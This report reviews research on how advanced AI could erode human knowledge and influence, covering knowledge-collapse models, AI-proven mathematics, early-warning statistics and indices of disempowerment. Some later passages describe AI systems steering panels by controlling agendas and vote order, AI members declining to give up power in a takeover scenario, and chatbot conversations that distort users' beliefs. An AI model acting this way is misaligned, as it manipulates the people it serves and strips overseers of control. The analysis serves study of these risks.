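The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. In this model, the critical value is 4. To see why, suppose little general knowledge is left and then three quarters of that disappears. The reward for effort halves, and the effort needed to maintain the remaining knowledge falls to a sixteenth. With an elasticity of 4, halving the reward cuts effort to a sixteenth (½⁴), just enough to maintain the remaining knowledge. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to 1/32, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls only to an eighth, and knowledge recovers.

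| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | Settles at a positive level, which is lower when advice is more accurate |
| Above 4 | Below a critical level | Either stays high or collapses, depending on how much there was at the start |
| Above 4 | Above the critical level | Collapses from any starting point |

In the middle row, more accurate advice widens the range of knowledge levels that lead to collapse. People put in less effort at every level of knowledge, so a community needs more knowledge to sustain itself. A profession that was safely above the threshold could fall below it just because its AI improved, without having lost any knowledge.

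An elasticity above 4 is a strong response, since a 10% lower reward would have to cut effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity for any real profession. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that professional norms, curiosity and obligation can keep people learning when the reward falls. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, likewise predicts that in professions with mandatory training, AI will erode knowledge but not eliminate it. But the critical value is lower if the public benefit comes mainly from people's hardest work. For example, if halving effort cut their contribution to general knowledge by three quarters, an elasticity above 2 would be enough for a collapse.

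The available evidence measures online activity more than knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found people posting less on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and contributing less to Wikipedia on topics that ChatGPT handles well. These declines fit the model, but some of the lost questions may have been routine ones that would have taught nobody anything new.

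### How accurate should the advice be?

People always benefit at first from more accurate advice, because they can combine it with what they already know. Acemoglu and colleagues find that long-run welfare, meaning the value of good decisions minus the cost of effort, rises with accuracy up to a point and then falls. This result depends on a technical condition about how much people know of their own circumstances without effort. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could ban the advice temporarily while general knowledge recovers, then permanently cap its accuracy at the level that maximizes welfare.

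Setting a cap on accuracy would be risky. Where collapse is possible and the community is very large, the best accuracy in the model is more than 80% of the accuracy that causes the collapse. A regulator who overestimated the collapse point by a quarter, and set the cap at the same fraction of that estimate, would therefore allow enough accuracy to cause the collapse. A cap would also mean deliberately giving today's patients worse advice to guard against a danger that nobody has yet measured.

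Better knowledge sharing has no such drawback in the model. When more people pool what they learn, for example through open case records or public forums, each person's effort helps more colleagues. General knowledge and welfare rise, and the community can tolerate more accurate AI. But the returns diminish. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in the number of people sharing raises the critical accuracy by about the same amount.

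AI could also produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include this, calling it "synthetic data", and expect it to work best where a computer can check the results, as in games or formal proofs. Knowledge then can't fall to zero, because AI keeps adding some. More accurate AI advice still lowers the long-run level of knowledge, as long as AI's contribution can't fully replace what people discover.

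### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI producing knowledge that a computer can check. On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. This also settled the original Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open for 167 years. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines long. The proof-checking software Lean has verified it, but mathematicians have not yet identified its main ideas.

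Both models are about what people know and can do, so it matters whether such a proof counts as human knowledge. Mathematicians can use the theorem immediately, but they can't yet apply the method to another problem or teach it. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao warned that proofs could arrive faster than people can review and absorb them.

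Younger mathematicians were already worried about their prospects. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. DeepTech adds that more than three quarters felt less motivated to do research. Some respondents feared that universities would spend money on AI instead of junior posts. Another said their first paper came from simple but tedious calculations that an older student had passed on to them. AI could now do those calculations, but they had also given the respondent a research project and a mentor.

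The survey is good evidence that many young mathematicians were discouraged, but it doesn't measure how many will leave. It counts someone whose chance of staying fell from 80% to 75% the same as someone who has given up. The organisers, who say the survey was not rigorous, spread it through colleagues and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Almost all the answers came before the October release, so opinions may have changed since.

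The survey also didn't test anyone's skill, so it can't show that a tipping point exists or is near. But it suggests that people may respond strongly when the reward for learning falls, which bears on one part of Acemoglu and colleagues' model. The effects would take a long time to appear, because professors who trained before AI will keep working for decades. A field could seem healthy long after it had stopped training enough successors.

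Other mathematicians are optimistic, including many of the more than 20 whom a reporter interviewed in the summer for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career", but an established professor already has the skill and the job that a student is still trying to get. Daniel Litt, a professor at the University of Toronto, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that human expertise in mathematics could be lost entirely. He thinks this is unlikely but wants mathematicians to act.

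Chess gives some reason to hope that people will keep up skills in which AI has surpassed them. Computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, yet people still train hard because they want to play well themselves. Park and colleagues' model omits this motive, since people in it delegate whenever the AI is good enough. Many mathematicians also love their subject, but they usually need a salary to work on it full time.

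In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) note that AI can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour. They propose that mathematics departments rely less on published papers when hiring and more on talks, discussion, mentoring and oral examinations. Young mathematicians would then have a practical reason to understand proofs that AI had found.

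## Statistical warning signs before a tipping point

Nobody has located a tipping point in a real court or profession, so a warning sign that people could use without knowing where the threshold lies would be very useful. Ecologists and climate scientists look for such signs in how a system recovers from small disturbances. Near some thresholds recovery takes longer, which they call critical slowing down. The system's fluctuations then grow larger, and each measurement becomes more like the one before. In principle, people could spot these changes in ordinary records without knowing what caused them.

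### Why recovery slows near a threshold

As a clear lake's stable level and its unstable balance point move closer together, the pull back to clear water weakens, and it vanishes when they meet. Near a tipping point like this, the speed of recovery is proportional to the distance to the threshold, so halving the distance halves the speed. Slow recovery is a warning only in systems where recovery slows as the threshold gets closer. The benefits office that fixed small faults within a day but could not survive a large one recovered quickly even though its threshold was close.

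A simple model shows what this does to a series of measurements. Let x be the difference between a system's current level and its normal one:

x(t+1) = φ · x(t) + noise

Here φ (phi) is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later, and the noise is a fresh random disturbance with variance σ². As the system nears the threshold, φ approaches 1. Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, their variance V must satisfy V = φ²V + σ², which gives:

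variance of x = σ² / (1 − φ²)

The half-life of a disturbance is ln 0.5 / ln φ steps.

| φ | Variance of x | Half-life of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 1 step |
| 0.7 | 1.96σ² | 1.9 steps |
| 0.9 | 5.26σ² | 6.6 steps |
| 0.99 | 50.3σ² | 69 steps |

In this model, φ is also the correlation between one measurement and the next, called lag-1 autocorrelation. Researchers usually remove any slow trend from a series, calculate the autocorrelation and variance in a moving window, and check whether both rise. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) uses an equation of this kind to explain the warning signs of a fishery's collapse.

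*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviews 229 studies that applied statistical warning signs to real data. Of these, 67.8% reported success, 3.4% reported failure, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. About 12% of the studies were in the social sciences, and none of those reported a clear failure. Dakos and colleagues advise caution because most of the researchers already knew that a tipping point had occurred, and journals tend to prefer positive results.

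### The Pueblo societies

The most detailed evidence from a human society concerns the Pueblo farmers of what is now the south-western United States. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) studied five breaks between about AD 500 and 1300, most of which brought new beliefs, social practices and building styles. Tree rings show when people felled the timber in Pueblo buildings, so the researchers could count the trees felled each year. They calculated the autocorrelation of these counts over the previous 60 years, or 20 years in the two shortest periods.

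Autocorrelation and variance rose before four of the five breaks. To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers made 1,000 scrambled versions of each series that kept its mix of fast and slow fluctuations. The combined probability of such strong rises in autocorrelation occurring by chance was 0.0038. Bad harvests alone don't explain the breaks, because conditions for growing maize also worsened sharply at other times without causing a break.

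No such signal preceded the last break, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region in the late 1200s. Scheffer and colleagues attribute this break to outside causes, including a severe climatic downturn. That is plausible, though they acknowledge this series was short and noisy.

They suggest that people's readiness to follow their neighbours kept the old order stable until discontent spread quickly. In their model, A is the average attitude, from −1 (content) to +1 (wanting change), P is how serious people think society's problems are, and k is the pressure to conform:

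A(next year) = tanh(P + k × A(this year) + noise)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. In this model, the share of a small disturbance that remains a year later is:

φ = k × (1 − A²)

If k is 1.5, φ rises from 0.29 when A is −0.9 to 0.77 when A is −0.7, and attitudes tip when φ reaches 1, at an A of about −0.58. Most people are still content shortly before the tipping point, but unrest after a failed harvest takes much longer to fade than it did earlier. Felled trees are only an indirect sign of this, since nobody can measure what Pueblo farmers thought.

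### The bias from studying only collapses

All the Pueblo periods ended in a break, and studying only such cases can make a warning sign look more reliable than it is. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this mistake to one in a Californian criminal trial. An expert had put the chance that a random person would match the offender's description at less than 1 in 12 million. But a few people among millions of innocent ones may match, so a match does not make someone almost certainly guilty. Similarly, a few among many stable systems will collapse by bad luck, and a historian who searches for collapses will find them.

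Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so the threshold never came closer, but 266 populations still collapsed. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in a random sample of simulations. A population can cross the threshold by chance only through a series of declines, which looks like slow recovery.

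The scrambled series in the Pueblo study do not remove this bias, because they did not have to end in a collapse. The bias is probably modest, since a few unlucky years make up only a small part of a 60-year window. A stronger test would compare the Pueblo periods with equally long records from societies that did not collapse.

### Do states become fragile as they age?

A later study of 324 premodern states, led by Marten Scheffer, found that the risk of a state's ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Curry (2024) notes in *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* that an earlier study of 42 empires had found that age made no difference, meaning that an empire that had lasted 150 years would be as likely to survive the next year as one that had lasted ten.

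The larger study is better evidence on this point, and a second database of 291 political units gave similar results. But Curry points out that many of the dates are uncertain and that a state's "termination" could mean anything from a new ruling elite to complete collapse. The pattern fits a gradual loss of resilience, but lifespans alone can't show that states recovered more slowly as they aged, or whether a particular state is close to its end.

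Modern states may also age differently. *Cliophysics*, a study of African political systems, found that in many countries a regime's risk of failure was high at first, then steady, and later rose again. A new government built around AI might likewise be most fragile in its first years.

### Modern markets, governments and beehives

The signal is less consistent in modern records. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* found no slowing down before stock market crashes. Prices became more variable before every known crash, but also seven times when no crash followed. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) examined seven waves of forced selling in cryptocurrency markets and found that the signals differed between them.

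Research on politics has not yet produced a tested warning sign. In *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, Jochim and Bornholdt (2026) built a computer model in which a measure of opinion fragmentation gives early warning of regime change. They also found that political violence clusters in time in Chinese and American records, as the model would suggest, but this clustering does not show that fragmentation would have warned of any real regime change.

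*Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) traced countries' paths through the V-Dem database, which scores political institutions. It found only a few stable regions, which shifted over time, and found that very large steps were more common than a bell curve would predict. This is a problem for using variance as a warning sign, because one rare jump can dominate the variance of a whole series.

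*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) found slowing down in 88.2% of students before they dropped out. The value of this signal depends on how often students who stay also show it. For example, if 10% of students drop out and 80% of those who stay also show slowing down, seeing the signal in a student would raise the estimated chance of dropping out only from 10% to 11%.

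*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared collapsing and surviving honey bee colonies using temperature records from ten Italian hives. Five had a mite infestation and later collapsed, while five received treatment and survived. The researchers scored each warning sign by how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

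| Warning sign | Score on daily averages | Score on readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but the researchers' simulations suggest a reason for the poor results. Their model colony has a threshold at which recovery should slow down, yet the signal became statistically clear only after about 1,600 days of data, and one year was never enough. Proverbio and colleagues therefore separate three questions: whether a system should slow down at all, whether the available data can reveal the slowdown, and whether the signal predicts collapse.

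### Missed alarms and false alarms

*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) explains that critical slowing down can warn of tipping when conditions change slowly and random disturbances are small. A single large shock can cause tipping without this warning. If a million AI-written claims arrived in one week, they could push a court past its threshold even though its recovery times had looked normal until then. Tipping caused by the speed of change may also come with little or no warning.

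Even when a system approaches a tipping point slowly, there may be no warning signs. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found this in fairly simple ecological models. Recovery slows only in a particular combination of variables, and the variable that people measure may not reflect the slowdown. In a court, for example, the number of open cases might recover as quickly as ever while the quality of rulings recovered more and more slowly. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) adds that when some parts of a system react faster than others, the fast parts can hide the signal until the system is very close to the threshold.

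The signals can also give false alarms. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals but have no tipping point. One reason for false alarms is that the variance formula depends on both φ and the size of the disturbances. Variance roughly quadruples if φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but it also quadruples if φ stays the same and the disturbances double in size. Larger surges of claims could therefore be mistaken for a sign that the court is failing.

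Autocorrelation is harder to misread in this way, but it also depends on the disturbances. Morr and Boers (2024) point out in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise* that both signs are reliable only if each disturbance is independent of earlier ones and their general pattern stays the same. AI could easily break these conditions. A law firm that starts filing thousands of AI-written claims will probably keep doing so for months, which would make the court's backlog more persistent even if the judges worked as well as ever. As a partial check, Dakos and colleagues suggest looking for the same signals in the disturbances themselves.

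Short records make all these problems worse. With n measurements, the standard error of an estimate of φ is roughly:

√((1 − φ²) / n)

With twenty yearly figures and a true lag-1 autocorrelation (φ) of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.19. The estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.12 and 0.88, a range that covers both a healthy institution and one close to its threshold. Most official statistics on AI cover far fewer than twenty years.

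### Could a court's backlog give a warning?

A court's backlog is one of the more promising series, because courts can count it often and each surge of claims tests their recovery again. Suppose a court normally has a certain number of open claims, and a surge leaves it with more. Each month staff clear a share c of the excess by working overtime. But people who are kept waiting send reminders or file again, which adds g new filings for every claim in the excess:

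φ = 1 − c + g

If c is 0.5 and g is zero, the excess halves every month. If g rises to 0.4, φ becomes 0.9 and the excess takes 6.6 months to halve. Once g exceeds 0.5, the backlog grows by itself. This court therefore has a real threshold, and its recovery slows as g approaches it.

To use the method, the court would need to record its open claims, new filings, decisions and staff numbers every month, so that analysts could allow for holidays and changes in staffing. Five years of records from a healthy period and another five for comparison would be enough to reliably detect a rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.9, but not from 0.5 to 0.7. Weekly records would help little, because one week's backlog is so similar to the next that each extra figure adds little information. They would raise the smaller difference from about 1.4 standard errors to 1.7, and analysts usually look for at least 2.

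A court that makes its test more sensitive gets more false alarms but is less likely to miss an approaching threshold. Boettiger and Hastings measured this trade-off in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), using simulated data from a population at 40 points in time. They tested two methods. The first uses variance alone, and the second compares how well a model of a stable system and a model of a system approaching a threshold fit the data. The table applies their error rates to an imagined country with 400 courts, of which 20 are approaching a threshold.

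| Test | Failing courts detected | Failing courts missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, strict setting | 5 | 15 | 19 | 21% |
| Variance, sensitive setting | 18 | 2 | 186 | 9% |
| Comparing two models, strict setting | 12 | 8 | 19 | 39% |

The rates for real courts could be better or worse, since these come from a simulated population whose threshold suits the method. An alarm with a one-in-five chance of being correct can still be worth acting on if the response does less than a fifth of the harm it would prevent. Inspecting the court's procedures might meet that condition, but closing the court to new claims probably would not.

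Officials who receive too many false alarms stop trusting a warning system. One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for a second signal. In simulations of recovering cod stocks, *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* found that requiring signals in two consecutive years cut false alarms to 7% while still detecting up to 83% of recoveries, though the warnings came later. Combining several kinds of data can also help. A warning system for COVID-19 outbreaks in American counties produced 617 false alarms with a simple method and 110 when it combined several sources, according to *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems*.

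Whether a warning would come in time depends on how fast the court declines. Suppose φ rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 over ten years. A five-year window mostly reflects conditions two or three years earlier, so the rise would typically become clear in about the eighth year. That leaves roughly two years to recruit and train judges, which might be enough. If the same rise took only four years, the warning would probably come just a few months before the threshold, or after it. AI could cause a rise this fast, for example if claimants began using software that sent a reminder every day.

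The court could get an earlier warning by measuring c and g directly. If clerks marked every filing that repeated or chased an earlier claim, managers could see g rise from 0.1 to 0.3 within a few months. They would also know what to fix, and could perhaps do so by sending claimants regular updates. But the court would need to know which feedback is dangerous, and critical slowing down was supposed to provide a warning without that knowledge.

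A backlog series would also not show any loss of judges' skill, because software that drafts rulings helps staff clear a surge faster and so lowers φ. To find out how well the judges would cope without the software, the court would have to switch it off for a week every few months and record how long they took to catch up.

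## Measuring whether a society can still adapt

Switching off a court's drafting software is one way to test whether the judges could still draft without it. Researchers have proposed many other ways to measure how well committees, companies and countries could cope with advanced AI.

A useful measure should change before the damage occurs. The number of people wrongly refused benefits is important, but by the time it rises, people have already been harmed. The measure should also track the capacity to adapt rather than how well things work now. Claimants may be satisfied and decisions fast in an office where nobody could replace the software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly distinguishes between how much influence people have now and how likely they are to keep or regain it. A ministry that delegates most of its decisions but keeps trained staff would score low on the first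 and high on the second.

Finally, the measure should distinguish adapting from transforming. If an index rises both when a court improves its procedures and when a legislature replaces the judges, a rise doesn't show whether the society is adapting or transforming. Folke and colleagues' boundary between the two suggests checking whether people could easily reverse the change.

### Scoring a country

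Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose a way to score a whole country in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They argue that tests of an AI model alone can't predict its harm, because the same model is more dangerous where hospitals are weak or computers are unpatched. Their indicators fall into three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that leave a society more exposed, such as heavy use of online banking. Coping capacity covers what a country can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce a risk or prepare for it over years, such as training security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

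Gandhi and colleagues chose indicators for two risks, cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, and tried them on Australia using public data. They did not attempt an overall score. The results depend heavily on the indicator.

| Subject | Broad ranking | More direct measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 5th in the world for health system capacity | 2.5 beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 |
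| Chemical and biological emergencies | 15th in the world for emergency planning | 2 of 6 Queensland hospitals in a survey had held relevant training in the previous year |
| Cybersecurity | Top tier of a United Nations agency's index | 15% of government bodies met the required practices in 2024 |

The figures on the right seem closer to what people could do in an emergency, although six hospitals are too few to represent a country. Other indicators measure this less directly. The trial uses the 1.8 million Australian developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for the supply of cybersecurity professionals. In another entry, "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's AI model, gave Australia's health plan for such attacks a B minus against a NATO standard. An AI model's grade of a country's defences against AI is convenient to get, but it is a poor substitute for watching a hospital carry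 out the plan.

The main difficulty was that Gandhi and colleagues had no baseline. They had neither defined an adequate level nor collected the same data for other countries, so they could not say whether Australia's figures were good enough. International comparison would solve only part of this problem, since even the top-ranked countries might be unable to cope. It would be more useful to compare the demands of a specific shock with the capacity to meet them. If an attack could send 2,000 people to hospital in a city with 300 free beds, the city has a serious shortage, however well its country ranks.

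The framework does well on timing because officials can count stockpiles and trained staff before any attack. Its record on capacity is mixed, as the table shows. It can't distinguish adapting from transforming because Gandhi and colleagues include transformative capacity in adaptive capacity "for now". An earlier abstract of the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* listed "transformation potential" as a separate category. The later version's examples of transformation include AI-enabled cyber defence and AI early-warning systems, which are mostly new tools for existing institutions. A country could have all of them and still be unable to replace its tax system if taxes on wages no longer funded public services.

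The framework also leaves out the risk that people lose control of AI. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but thought the available definitions were too undeveloped. They suggest that later versions could cover over-reliance on AI and loss of skill, which are closer to the concerns about gradual disempowerment.

### Scoring a company

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) reverses the framework's perspective. It examines how a company's decisions about AI agents make society more or less resilient, rather than treating society as the setting in which the company releases AI. Of its 16 indicators, four concern vulnerability, such as how much an agent may do without approval, and four concern coping, such as the means to halt an agent. The other eight concern adaptive capacity, and two of those count as transformative.

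To try out the indicators, Simons and colleagues searched 21 of Microsoft's public documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. The documents covered the indicators best where safety also helps sell products. They describe in detail how Microsoft gives each agent an identity, logs its actions and tests its capabilities, and how its AI tools defend against cyberattacks.

Coverage was weaker for commitments that could cost the company money. Simons and colleagues found no commitment to emergency shutdown or to compensating people harmed by an agent, and little public reporting of incidents. Microsoft sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, but a model at the critical level, which includes the ability to fully automate AI research, faces "further review and mitigations" rather than a ban. The documents also encourage customers to move from AI assistants to highly autonomous "digital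 workers", which the researchers say adds to society's vulnerability.

Counting passages alone would have given a very different picture. Risk thresholds had 25 passages, the most of any indicator, and error remediation had 15, which put it in the top four. But in these documents "remediation" usually means repairing a computer system, not making amends to a person. This matters because Simons and colleagues suggest basing future scorecards on the share of recommended actions that a company's documents cover. A company that knew about the scoring could improve its result by publishing more.

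Simons and colleagues stress that they measured disclosure rather than practice. Microsoft may have shutdown procedures that it doesn't publish, or publish procedures that its staff don't follow. The researchers also treat transformative capacity as part of adaptive capacity, and concede that this may understate the difference between the two. A platform for controlling AI agents could count as either, depending on how far it reshapes society, and nobody knows that when the platform launches.

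### An index of exposure to democratic decline

A pilot index scores 27 countries on their exposure to democratic backsliding that AI could make worse, a danger closer to the loss of human control. The score combines 117 indicators grouped under five drivers: economic inequality, a polluted information environment, divisions within the elite, weak state capacity and political polarisation. A higher score means less exposure. Denmark scores highest, at 86.2, and China lowest, at 28.6.

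The index's designers want to detect exposure before the harm occurs, because they think AI could make democratic decline harder to reverse. That is a good reason to look for early signs, but the ranking may mostly reflect which countries are democratic now. Only 29 of the 117 indicators concern AI, and the rest describe the general health of a democracy. The designers included these partly so that an authoritarian state would score worse than a democracy with the same AI capability. The top ten are all liberal democracies, as one would expect from this design.

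The ranking also depends on how one averages the five drivers. New Zealand ranks 10th with an ordinary (arithmetic) average but 19th with a geometric one, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root. Suppose Country A scores 80 on four drivers and 30 on polarisation, while Country B scores 68 on all five:

arithmetic average of A = (80 + 80 + 80 + 80 + 30) ÷ 5 = 70

geometric average of A = (80 × 80 × 80 × 80 × 30)^(1/5) ≈ 66

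Country B scores 68 on both methods, so it is behind on the first and ahead on the second. An ordinary average lets strong drivers fully make up for a weak one, which makes sense if good courts and newspapers can contain the effects of a polarised public. If losses spread from one system to another, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a weak driver should get more weight. Choosing an average therefore means making an assumption about how democracies fail, and the 117 indicators don't show which assumption is right.

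A government could also improve its position in the index, within limits, if it stopped publishing an embarrassing statistic. When a country has no figure for an indicator, the index leaves that indicator out of the country's score without a penalty.

The index would probably be poor at identifying a successful transformation. Its designers treat falling reliance on broad income taxes as a danger, because a government with other revenue may care less about its citizens. But a country might deliberately replace those taxes with income from publicly owned AI and give its citizens a protected share. The risk of neglect would then depend on how well the law protected that share, which the amount of income tax doesn't measure.

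### Counting who can decide without whom

Country scores cover conditions that affect people's influence, while a model from the research organisation RAND measures influence more directly. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) builds on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whenever they agree, regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

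Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. On a five-member panel that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows their make-up as AI systems replace people on the panel.

| AI members | Trios of people only | Mixed trios | Trios of AI only |
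|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, AI still needs at least one human vote, and the three people can decide alone if they all agree. With three AI members, AI can decide alone, and the two people can do nothing without an AI vote. The minimal coalition's composition shows this change, but its size doesn't, because it is three in every row. The first column gives an earlier warning, since it has already dropped from ten to one with two AI members, when AI still can't decide anything alone.

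Counting seats can also understate AI's influence. Suppose the two AI members are copies of the same model and always vote together, while each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way. The AI pair loses only when all three people vote against it, so it wins seven times in eight. Each person wins only five times in eight. A ministry using the metric would therefore have to find out which AI members share a model or supplier.

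Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce people's collective influence. People can lose their place in decisions, as when a panel shrinks from five people to three because software now does two members' work. AI can gain decision-making power, as in the table. Or it can control the agenda by shaping the options people choose from.

In the model, the end point is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictatorship would also fit this description, so the coalition's membership also matters. In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover their influence once AI is in that position. The AI systems would have to agree to give up power, people might lack the skills to take over from them, and removing them from so many institutions would be expensive and complex.

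These reasons go beyond who holds which votes. AI makes all the decisions on an all-AI panel, but the arrangement is reversible if a legislature can dissolve the panel and appoint five competent people. Coalition counts can show when people can no longer decide without AI, a useful sign that an institution may be transforming. Determining whether they could go back also requires checking the legislature's powers, the supply of qualified people and the cost of the change.

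### What a count of seats misses

Suppose the panel consists of five people and an AI system prepares its meetings. If the system picks three proposals from forty, the panel can't choose any of the other thirty-seven, and its members may never hear of them. Counting seats would not reveal this loss of influence, because all ten possible groups of three members contain only people.

AI could steer the result by setting the order of the votes, even if the panel saw every option. Suppose a benefits office is short of money, and the panel must choose between hiring staff, buying software and cutting opening hours. Two members rank the options in that order. Two others rank software first, then cuts, then hiring. The fifth ranks cuts first, then hiring, then software. Hiring beats software by three votes to two, software beats cuts by four to one, and cuts beat hiring by three to two. If the panel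 votes on two options first and then compares the winner with the third, the third option always wins.

| First vote | Winner of the first vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring or software | Hiring | Cuts |
| Software or cuts | Software | Hiring |
| Cuts or hiring | Cuts | Software |

Whoever sets the order can therefore obtain any of the three results without changing any votes. Human officials have always had this power, but an AI system could exercise it over thousands of panels at once. The order makes no difference, however, when one option would beat every other in a direct vote and everyone votes sincerely.

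*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proposes an index that weights each AI system by its autonomy and by how many others it influences, rather than by seats:

index = average over all AI systems of (autonomy × relative influence)

Relative influence is the number of others that a system affects, divided by the largest number that any AI system affects. If the system that prepares the meetings has an autonomy of 0.9 and affects all five members, the index is 0.9. Counting seats would miss this influence. But because the index is an average, adding harmless systems lowers it. If the office adds nine note-taking assistants, each with an autonomy of 0.1 and affecting only one member, the index falls to about 0.11, although the first system has as much influence as before. Reporting the highest value alongside the average would show that this influence remains.

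The panel could also measure agenda control directly. In a random tenth of its cases, two people could each draw up a shortlist without seeing the AI's, and the panel could choose from all three lists combined. If the panel often chose an option missing from the AI's list, the AI would be narrowing the options enough to affect decisions. People's shortlists differ too, so the panel should compare this rate with how often its choice is missing from one person's list.

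RAND suggests simpler trends to watch, such as how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system covers. A falling override rate can mean either that the AI has improved or that reviewers are missing more of its errors. Suppose AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers overturn 40 of those, for an override rate of 4%. If the rate later falls to 0.8%, the AI may have made only 10 errors, of which reviewers caught 8, or it may still have made 50, of which they caught 8. Managers could tell these cases apart by planting known errors among the recommendations and recording how many the reviewers catch.

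### Measuring influence in the economy, culture and conversation

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of the systems in which they fear people could lose influence. For the economy, they would track AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends unsupervised. For culture, they would track how much popular content people create and how common close relationships with AI become. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in law and security, and how much democratic procedures still influence outcomes.

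These measures cover more of society than a count of votes, but several would be hard to define. If AI drafts a merger plan and the directors approve it after a ten-minute discussion, it is unclear who mainly made the decision. AI's share of national income is difficult to isolate because the money reaches the owners of software and data centres as profit. Unsupervised spending looks more practical, since a company could count the payments AI made without a person's approval. It would also rise before a mistake became expensive. But it measures only how much people have delegated, so a firm that could cancel the arrangement tomorrow would look the same as one that couldn't.

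Kulveit and colleagues also want early warnings that losses of human influence are spreading between systems, such as a growing role for AI in political lobbying. Tracking that role could show whether economic influence is turning into political influence. The complexity of legislation is a weaker sign, because lawmakers wrote long and obscure laws well before AI.

*Who's in Charge?* now provides direct evidence about individuals. Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025, using Claude itself to rate whether each one could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word.

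Anthropic reports that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to create false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

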